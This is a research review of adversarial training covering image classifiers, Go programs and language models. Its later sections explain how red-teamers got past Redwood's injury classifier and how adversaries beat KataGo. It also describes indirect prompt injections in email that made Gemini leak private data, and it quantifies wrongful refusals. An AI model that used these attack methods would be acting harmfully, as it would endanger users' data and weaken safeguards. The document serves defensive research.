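Take the loss θx, where the developer chooses θ to lower it and the attacker chooses x to raise it. The solution is θ = x = 0, where neither can gain by moving alone. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the new values are

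θ′ = θ − 0.1x and x′ = x + 0.1θ.

The squared distance from the solution is then

(θ − 0.1x)² + (x + 0.1θ)² = 1.01(θ² + x²).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √1.01, an increase of about 0.5%. Starting from (1, 0), the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and keeps spiralling outwards, doubling its distance about every 140 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral, but the pair still moves outwards. If the attacker moves after the developer, using the new θ, the pair circles the solution without reaching it.

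A full inner search removes the spiral in this example. If x must stay between −1 and 1 and the attacker always finds the best x, every update moves θ by 0.1 towards zero until θ starts to jump back and forth across zero. The jumps die out if the updates shrink. PGD training is closer to this case because it runs several search steps before each weight update and keeps changes to the input within fixed limits.

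Simultaneous steps sometimes work on real networks. A method called "free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the weights and the image in a single pass, and carries the attacker's last change over to the next batch. In Wong and colleagues' tests, it reached 46.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR10. Simultaneous steps are probably more likely to fail when the attacker is itself a network that learns over many rounds, like the trained attackers now used against language models. Tramèr and colleagues warned that such an attacker would need careful tuning, because either side might overpower the other.

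### When the attacker maximises the wrong loss

The min-max objective is zero-sum, meaning the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the developer tries to lower. Robey, Latorre, Cevher and two colleagues argue that this is a mistake. Developers care about whether the answer is wrong, but a yes/no outcome has no useful gradient, so they train on a smooth loss that is high whenever the answer is wrong. Lowering this loss limits the number of errors, but an attacker can raise it without causing any, because the loss can also be high when the answer is right.

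For example, suppose there are ten classes and the attacker must choose between two changes to the input. The first leaves the network very unsure, with a probability of 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for one other and 0.10 for each of the rest. The answer is still correct, and the loss is −ln 0.11 ≈ 2.2. The second change gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the answer is wrong, but the loss is only −ln 0.49 ≈ 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first change and misses the failure.

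One method gives the attacker a different goal from the training loss. For each wrong class, it searches for the change to the input that most increases that class's score relative to the correct class, then keeps the most successful change. The resulting score difference is positive exactly when the network's answer is wrong, so a perfect search would find a failure whenever one exists. The developer still trains on the usual smooth loss.

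On CIFAR10, ordinary ten-step training reached 46.7% robust accuracy at its best point but only 39.9% at the end. The new method reached 45.7% at its best point and 45.4% at the end, so it almost eliminated robust overfitting. It did not raise the peak, and it needs a separate search for every wrong class. This is good evidence that the attacker's goal affects overfitting, but it is not evidence that the zero-sum objective keeps peak robustness low.

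### Searching through text

A search through text has to replace whole tokens, so it cannot follow the gradient in small steps. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient describes how the objective would change if those numbers changed slightly. Replacing a token usually changes them a lot, so the gradient only roughly predicts the effect, and the search must run the model on many candidate replacements to find ones that work.

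Chen and colleagues report that the fastest gradient-based attacks on language models take about one minute per example on a graphics processor (GPU). Running one such search for each of their 19,157 training examples would take about 320 GPU-hours. Instead, they had one language model propose eight injections, the model in training respond to all of them, and a third model score the responses. The best injection goes into the next round, and there are 30 rounds, for a total of 240 attempts per example. By comparison, the search in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 training took seven gradient steps per image.

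The full run took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, plus the use of commercial models to propose and score injections. It is not clear that this takes fewer resources than a gradient-based search, but it produces readable text, while gradient-based attacks tend to produce gibberish that a filter can catch. Training a larger model on the saved injections took seven hours on eight GPUs. Reusing old attacks saves a lot of computation, but the attacks no longer adapt to the model being trained.

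Another way to save computation is to change the embeddings directly, even if the result may not correspond to any real text. The search can then use PGD, as *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach by giving more weight to the examples on which the attack is most successful.

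The harmful embeddings may be far from any text an attacker could type. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that a successful adversarial embedding consistently stopped working when it was replaced by real tokens, because their embeddings were too far from the original. Training on embeddings may therefore correct many failures that no text can cause, while missing some that text can cause. Chen and colleagues tried this kind of training against prompt injection and found that it was faster but did not work well.

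### When a robust model exists but learning it is infeasible

Better searches and objectives might overcome all these difficulties, but some tasks have a robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task that a simple linear classifier can learn when there is no attacker. A robust classifier also exists, and a moderate number of examples contain enough information to identify it. But the paper proves that learning a robust classifier takes an exponential number of steps for any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages, which includes many standard methods, such as gradient descent on random batches.

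*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a string of bits and the first bit is the label. If the label is 1, the remaining bits are random. If the label is 0, they come from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits without a secret key.

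An ordinary classifier can always be right by reading the first bit. If an attacker sets that bit to 0, the classifier has to distinguish random bits from pseudorandom ones in the rest of the input. A classifier with the key built in can do this, even if the attacker also changes a few other bits, but no efficient algorithm can work out the key from examples. Degwekar and colleagues also constructed tasks in which a robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits but is still infeasible to learn. Their proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most of cryptography also requires.

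They also proved a converse: if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is infeasible, in their sense, then the task can be used to build a one-way function. They would be very surprised if image recognition could be used for cryptography, so they suggest that the right algorithm for natural tasks may not have been found yet. However, their definition of "infeasible" is demanding, because it requires a single efficient attacker that reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. A natural task could be hard in a weaker sense without being useful for cryptography.

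Unlimited computation would not always help either. If a family of classifiers has finite VC dimension, its flexibility is limited enough to guarantee ordinary learning from a finite number of examples. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) shows that for some of these families and some sets of allowed input changes, no learning rule that picks a member of the family can guarantee robustness on new inputs, however many examples it gets. This includes the rule that minimises the worst-case training loss exactly. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that a rule that may pick a classifier from outside the family always succeeds, although it sometimes needs exponentially many examples. The theorem does not show that practical neural networks are among the families where robust learning fails in this way.

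### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Other theorems are more encouraging. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) took a first step towards proving that adversarial training reaches a low worst-case loss on its training examples, but the result could require exponentially wide networks and exponentially long training. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduced both requirements to polynomial for ReLU networks. The proof relies on very wide networks, which have a solution close to their random starting weights. Low worst-case loss also requires that the norm balls around differently labelled examples do not overlap, because any input in an overlap would need two labels.

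These theorems concern the training examples, so they are consistent with the hardness results, which concern new inputs. In the task with the pseudorandom generator, a wide enough network could memorise the correct label for every altered training example and still do no better than guessing on new ones. Robust overfitting is a milder form of this gap between performance on training examples and on new inputs.

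Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that robust overfitting is avoidable in classification, although they also concluded that some gap between robustness on the training data and on new inputs is inevitable. If the classes are well separated and the network is large enough, infinitely many settings of the weights have almost no worst-case error on the training data and also do well on new inputs under attack. The proof constructs these weights directly, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent would find them.

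## What does meeting the specification cost in accuracy?

When adversarial training makes a network robust, it usually also makes the network less accurate on ordinary inputs, as happened with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network. Developers may be able to eliminate this loss if it comes from too little data or poor training methods, but if it is unavoidable, they have to decide how much accuracy on ordinary inputs to give up.

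### A task where the two goals conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of the input equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each is only weakly informative.

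Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches 99.87% of the time. The first feature matches the label only 95% of the time, so an ordinary classifier does best by relying on the average.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can push all the weak features towards the wrong label at once. Each change is tiny compared with the feature's natural variation, but together they move the weak features' average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so its sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The first feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so it is still easy to read.

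Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − e has robust accuracy of at most

e · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones. If it is right on 96% of ordinary inputs, the limit is 76%.

The proof compares attacked +1 examples with ordinary −1 examples. Their weak features have the same distribution, so only the first feature can tell them apart. For weak features drawn from this distribution, let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the first feature is +1, and b the probability that it answers +1 when the first feature is −1. On ordinary −1 examples, the classifier is wrong with probability (1 − p)a + pb. On attacked +1 examples, it is right with probability pa + (1 − p)b. Since p is at least ½, the second probability is at most p/(1 − p) times the first. The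 same argument works with the labels swapped, and averaging over the two labels gives the bound.

A classifier that reads only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, which is exactly the limit for e = 0.05. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that, when η is at least 4/√d, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. The lower clean accuracy here comes from the task rather than the training method, because no classifier can have higher clean accuracy and still reach 95% robust accuracy.

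### Are real images like this?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images with different labels are further apart than the usual attack size. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label, defined as the largest difference in any pixel. On CIFAR10 the smallest distance was 0.212 on a 0-to-1 scale, nearly seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. For photographs of house numbers it was about three times the attack size, after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy images.

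If differently labelled images are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r by picking the class that contains the nearest image. Such a change leaves the altered image within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so the right class stays nearest (a tie is possible when the change is exactly r). But building this classifier requires every image that could belong to each class, not just a training sample, so the theorem shows that such a classifier exists without showing how to learn it.

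The task used by Tsipras and colleagues does not meet the separation condition, because its normal distributions overlap. Their bound also requires an attack large enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's, but the usual attacks on images are much smaller than the distance between classes. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that even if a perfect classifier exists for some dataset, the best current models may get some of their accuracy from fragile features and would lose it under robust training.

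Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the difficulty is in learning from limited examples. Their PGD-trained CIFAR10 network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images but only 83.5% of unaltered test images. They then added dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of a network during training. On the house-number images, dropout raised TRADES's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so some of the gap remained.

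### How limited data can create the cost

Extra training examples with correct labels can make a model worse on ordinary inputs. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this with linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*.

Suppose the output depends on two input coordinates, with true weights (1, 0), and training always produces the smallest weights that fit the data. With no information about these coordinates, the learned weights are (0, 0). After training on one correct example, the input (1, 1) with output 1, they become (0.5, 0.5). This improves the first weight but makes the second, which was correct, wrong. If ordinary inputs have a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. Enough further examples would correct both weights.

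If this explanation is right, the drop in accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR10. Their remedy, robust self-training, was to train an ordinary classifier, use it to label 500,000 extra images, and then train a robust network on both the original and the extra images. The table gives their results for pixel changes of up to 8.

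| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points without the extra images and by 4.6 with them, compared with training on the same images without PGD. The extra images also made the PGD-trained network more robust.

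The loss in accuracy also depends on which changes the specification allows. When the attacker could rotate and shift images instead of changing pixels, robust training did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 95.0% compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it once there were many. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) offers a possible explanation for both this result and the shrinking gap on CIFAR10. In its simple models, the gap first widens with more data and then closes if the attacker is weak, but it remains even with infinite data if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer.

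### How many more examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, measured how much extra data robustness requires in a task with two classes and d input coordinates. The points in one class are scattered around a centre θ, and those in the other around −θ. The coordinates of θ are typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is larger, around d^(1/4).

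One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, whose weights are the example multiplied by its label. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up thousands of coordinates of a new input. An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε can shift every coordinate in the direction opposite to its weight's sign, so that the changes add up instead of cancelling. As in the linear example earlier, this lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is about ε · d · d^(1/4). Without the attack, the margin is about d, so the attack succeeds once ε is much above d^(−1/4).

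Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the classifier becomes robust when n is around ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning method needs at least about ε²√d/log d examples, which is only a factor of log d fewer. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates.

This penalty does not always apply. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a task in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needed many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounded each coordinate back to +1 or −1 did not. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why networks became robust on them much sooner than on colour photographs.

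The extra examples may not need labels. The stability term in TRADES does not use labels, and Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that a large set of unlabelled examples can supply most of the extra data that robustness needs.

### How many more parameters

A robust network may also have to be much larger. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied networks that fit noisy training labels more closely than the noise should allow. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, which is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. For n training examples with d coordinates and a network with P adjustable weights, they proved that, leaving out constants and logarithms,

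L ≥ √(nd/P).

About n weights are enough to fit n examples with d-dimensional inputs, but keeping the network's Lipschitz constant L small as well takes about nd weights. For many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function gives nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A particular function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has a probability of only about e^(−nd/L²) of fitting n noisy labels. A network with P weights of limited size can represent roughly e^P meaningfully different functions, so P must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels.

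Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with results from the digit networks of Mądry and colleagues. When they replaced the number of pixels with an estimate of how many independent ways the images vary, the law required one to ten million weights. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion weights, while robust networks at the time had at most about a billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative, and the match on digits is only rough.

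The law gives a minimum size, but a network of that size may still not be robust. The law also doesn't apply if training ends before the network starts to fit the noise, which may partly explain why early stopping helps against robust overfitting. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the result to further cases, including training examples that depend on one another and networks with several outputs.

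### The gap on current leaderboards

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack. If researchers have found a stronger attack on a model, it lists the lower accuracy under that attack. The table shows some of its CIFAR10 entries as of April 2026, for attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8.

| CIFAR10 classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
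| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Most robust entry | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| A mixture of an ordinary and a robust network | 95.2% | 69.7% |

The most robust CIFAR10 network still loses 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack. On CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best entry on RobustBench has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy, a gap of 32.5 points. Training networks so that their robustness can be proved has reduced accuracy even more. One such CIFAR10 network on the leaderboard has only 44.7% clean accuracy.

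The most robust network in the table is only one point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network beside it, but it is also larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, so this gap may understate the accuracy lost to robustness. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR10, 17.5 on CIFAR100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. When Bunzel kept only exact matches of design, the CIFAR100 gap fell to 14.0 points and the other two barely changed.

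The ten most robust CIFAR10 models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 93.7% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5%. The robust models therefore made, on average, more than ten times as many errors.

Lost accuracy can itself make a robot unsafe. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* that adversarially trained controllers made new kinds of errors in ordinary operation. A robot that resists tampered camera images but steers less reliably the rest of the time may have more accidents overall.

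### What more compute and data would buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of CIFAR10 networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data. They fitted the robust loss with a formula of the form

loss = A/P^α + B/n^β + E,

where P is the number of weights, n is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The formula also takes into account how realistic the synthetic images are.

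They used the fit to choose a better balance between network size and data, which produced the network at the top of RobustBench, with 73.7% robust accuracy. The fit also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs in use at the time. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends far beyond the data, and better training methods could change it.

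To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. If people would get all the other attacked images right, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled object. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5% and estimated human accuracy was 96.5%. The study is small, but it shows that part of the measured loss of accuracy comes from a bad specification, which requires the original label even when the attack has changed what the image shows.

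These images also weaken Yang and colleagues' argument. Some images within attack range of a horse look like another animal to people, even if the photographs in CIFAR10 are far apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distances only between images in the datasets, not between all images that could belong to each class.

Scaling looks more favourable when the input changes are not worst-case. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. The tests mostly used masks, random noise and common image corruptions, so the trend is weak evidence about robustness to an attacker who searches for the worst input.

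### Capability costs in language models

The loss of accuracy is harder to measure in language models, because no single accuracy figure covers everything they do. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, states that adversarial training harms ordinary capability, but the evidence it cites, from Tsipras and colleagues, comes from a constructed task and image classifiers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) also warns that adversarial training can harm performance on ordinary data. It finds that some models become more robust when they use more computation to answer each query, which would shift part of the burden from training to use.

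The best-studied comparison is with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers but does not search for worst-case inputs. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews the evidence on how RLHF affects accuracy. RLHF made OpenAI's InstructGPT worse on some public language tests, though mixing in some of the original training greatly reduced the decline. In another family of models, RLHF lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion weights and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. If adversarial training follows the same pattern, results from small models will overstate how much accuracy large ones lose, but results from image classifiers do not establish that it does.

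Canale also reanalysed public data on adversarially trained text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The computation needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computation for its defence, so the defence would use a smaller share of its total training computation. But the analysis did not measure lost capability. Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured how much must be given up to hold a fixed level of safety as model size changes.

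Capability tests can miss wrongful refusals. A mathematics test contains few questions that sound dangerous, so a model could keep its score while refusing many more harmless questions about medicines or computer security. To catch these refusals, developers also have to test the model on harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

### When the specification allows a refusal

The image specifications require the right label for every allowed input. A specification for a language model might forbid only certain outputs, so that refusing is always acceptable. Christiano has argued that requiring only acceptable behaviour on every input should not make a useful model much harder to train.

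A simple argument suggests that a model can meet the specification with almost no loss in average performance. Given any useful model and a detector that recognises every violation, we can build a second model that gives the first model's answer unless the detector flags it, in which case it refuses. The second model never violates the specification. If the first model violates it on one ordinary input in a million, the two models differ only that often, so the average loss is negligible. Similarly, Redwood Research found that a very strict classifier threshold hardly reduced the quality of the output in a story-writing task.

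A safe fallback can also remove the need to find the failing input. For example, anyone could make Jane Street's network meet the specification "the output is always 0" by fixing its output at 0, without solving the puzzle.

However, the argument only works if the detector can recognise a violation from the input and the output. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a violation is a wrong label, and nothing in the input reliably reveals which label is right. Suppose a classifier for that task abstains unless the first feature agrees with the average of the weak ones. On ordinary inputs it is right 94.9% of the time, abstains 5.1% of the time and is almost never wrong. But the first feature is misleading 5% of the time, and the attacker can then make the weak features agree with it. The classifier is therefore wrong on about 5% of attacked inputs, the same as if it could not abstain.

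No other rule for abstaining makes fewer errors under attack while answering as many ordinary inputs correctly. By the reasoning in the proof above, a classifier that is right on a share C of ordinary inputs is wrong on at least C(1 − p)/p of attacked ones, or C/19 when p = 0.95. To keep errors under attack below 0.1%, it could answer no more than 1.9% of ordinary inputs correctly. A fallback therefore makes it possible to meet the specification here, but only with a classifier that is almost useless.

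Most real specifications are probably somewhere between these two cases. A model can often recognise a request for instructions to build a weapon, but it may be unable to determine whether a piece of code will be used in an attack. Where it can't, it has to refuse harmless requests as well, and those are far more common. If 100 requests in a million are for something forbidden and the model refuses 1% of the rest, it wrongly refuses about 10,000 requests to stop at most 100 violations. The accuracy lost to the fallback therefore depends mostly on how well the model separates harmless requests from harmful ones, and very little on how rare the violations are.

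An attacker may also be able to trigger refusals on purpose. In the example above, they can make the classifier abstain on nearly all the inputs it would otherwise get right. These refusals don't violate the specification, but they could shut down a service that people depend on.

AISI lists a formal version of this problem as open. It asks whether a method for supervising AI systems can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee a limit on the overall loss of usefulness. It also notes a drawback during training, since a model that abstains on difficult inputs gives its overseers no answers to learn from.

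## How far has adversarial training got in language models and game-playing systems?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test of adversarial training in language models, in a project that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a story-writing system that never adds an injury to the story. This specification should be among the easier ones to meet, because it always allows the model to refuse.

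### Redwood's injury classifier

The system takes three sentences of a story and writes one more, which must not introduce an injury to any character. A language model trained on fan fiction proposes a sentence. A smaller model, the classifier, estimates the probability that the sentence contains an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another. An injury that the classifier misses is a violation. People can recognise injuries without special training, so the team could use paid contractors as its detector.

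The team first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of a prompt and a continuation. It then ran three rounds of attacks, training a new classifier after each round on all the data collected so far. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand and submitted those that the classifier scored below 5%, which gave 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets to produce another 12,514. In the third, contractors added 4,904 examples using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements.

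The team set a very strict threshold, discarding any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. This rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets and more than half of the sentences that the story-writing model proposed. Human raters still preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Discarding good sentences does little damage because most stories can continue in many harmless ways. Ziegler and colleagues warn that this may not hold for open-ended tasks in general.

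They then tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets from the ordinary distribution, of which 2,447 were injurious. Every classifier missed only two or three of the injurious snippets, including the baseline, which had no adversarial training. The low failure rate therefore came mainly from the strict threshold. With so few failures, they could not tell from this test whether adversarial training had helped.

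Failures were much easier to find by searching for them deliberately. Redwood estimated that finding one of the baseline's failures by labelling random snippets would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure.

| Contractor | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
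| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, both with and without the attack tool. For contractors without the tool, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. But the tool cancelled most of this gain. A contractor with the tool broke the final classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than a contractor without it needed to break the baseline.

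The training did correct some failures. The final classifier resisted most of the attacks that contractors had written against earlier versions. Attacks that worked on the final classifier usually worked on the earlier versions too, so training had missed most of its remaining failures rather than caused them.

### What a doubling is worth

Critics pointed out that high-stakes uses need a far larger improvement. The time needed to find a failure would have to double about 13 times to rise from 13 minutes to a year of full-time work. One critic had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude, and expected the first doubling to be the easiest.

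Redwood's team later agreed that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system with no failures that anyone could find, and that its first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random snippets or removed the worst failures. In about 40 minutes with the tool, a team member produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.1%.

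The team had several explanations. Contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier saw few blatant ones. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse the same few tricks. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of getting better at recognising injuries. It was also small, with 304 million weights, and learned little from the attacks. It gave scores below 0.5 to more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples, although most of them described injuries.

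Another drawback of the task was that the classifier could fail simply by misunderstanding a story. The team would have preferred a task in which causing a catastrophe takes skill, so that a model able to cause one should also be able to learn to avoid it. The team saw the project as evidence that robustness is hard to achieve, but not that better-run adversarial training would fail.

### A cleaner test in the game of Go

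The board game Go avoids several of these difficulties. The rules decide who has won, so there are no borderline cases or labelling errors. The best programs play far better than any human, so a lack of general ability can't explain their failures. They can produce unlimited practice games by playing against themselves, without paying anyone to label the results. An attacker can only make legal moves, and the rules don't force a program to trade ordinary playing strength for robustness.

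In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though human amateurs can beat the adversary. KataGo misjudges the safety of certain groups of stones that form a ring, a weakness known as the cyclic vulnerability. People easily learn to handle these positions. Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that avoids blunders a human would not make and that an adversary trained with little computation cannot reliably beat.

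Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend the Go program KataGo against adversarial attack. KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest, which was to start a small share of the program's practice games, well under 1%, from positions that the attack produces. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary against KataGo and then retrained KataGo against that adversary. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

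They tested each defence by training new adversaries against a frozen copy of the defended program. The adversaries could query its network but not see its weights. The table includes how much the defended program searched before each move, measured in visits (roughly, the positions it examines). KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
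|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Exploits an unrelated mistake | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
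| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. Most of the adversaries exploited the original weakness with slightly different arrangements of stones. People find these variations similar and no harder to defend against, but the defence KataGo had learned did not transfer between them.

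The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo usually won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained on, and with more search it nearly always beat the separately trained adversary too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Producing such a collection is difficult because training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

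The vision transformer's failure shows that convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself may never reach the positions it misjudges, and so never train on them.

These experiments are strong evidence that high average skill and a perfect specification are not enough for robustness. They do not show that every other domain must be harder, because a Go program has to choose a move in every position and cannot refuse or hand the game to someone else, even when it misjudges a group of stones.

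### Training language models on prompts that work

Early work on chatbots followed the same pattern as KataGo's first defence. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced a standard set of tests for harmful requests and an adversarial training method called R2D2, which trains a model to refuse prompts found by an automated attack. R2D2 gave the best robustness against that attack at the time. But because the main test used the same attack as the training, the result is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

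*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind later applied adversarial training to a commercial model, Gemini 2.5. The researchers generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, and automated attackers inserted instructions that made the model leak private data. To produce a correct response for each case, they gave the model an extra warning and kept only the responses that ignored the inserted instructions and did what the user had asked. They then trained the model on these responses and added reinforcement learning.

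Gemini 2.5 was tested against three automated attacks in two settings: email, which was part of its training, and calendar events, which were not. Across the six tests, attacks succeeded 42% of the time on average, compared with 89% for Gemini 2.0. The results varied greatly. In the calendar setting, one attack's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero, while another's fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

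The comparison is not controlled, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Its developers think its greater capability may have made it more susceptible to attacks in natural language. The training did not seem to reduce its general ability much, since an early version scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences.

### Filters and warnings around the model

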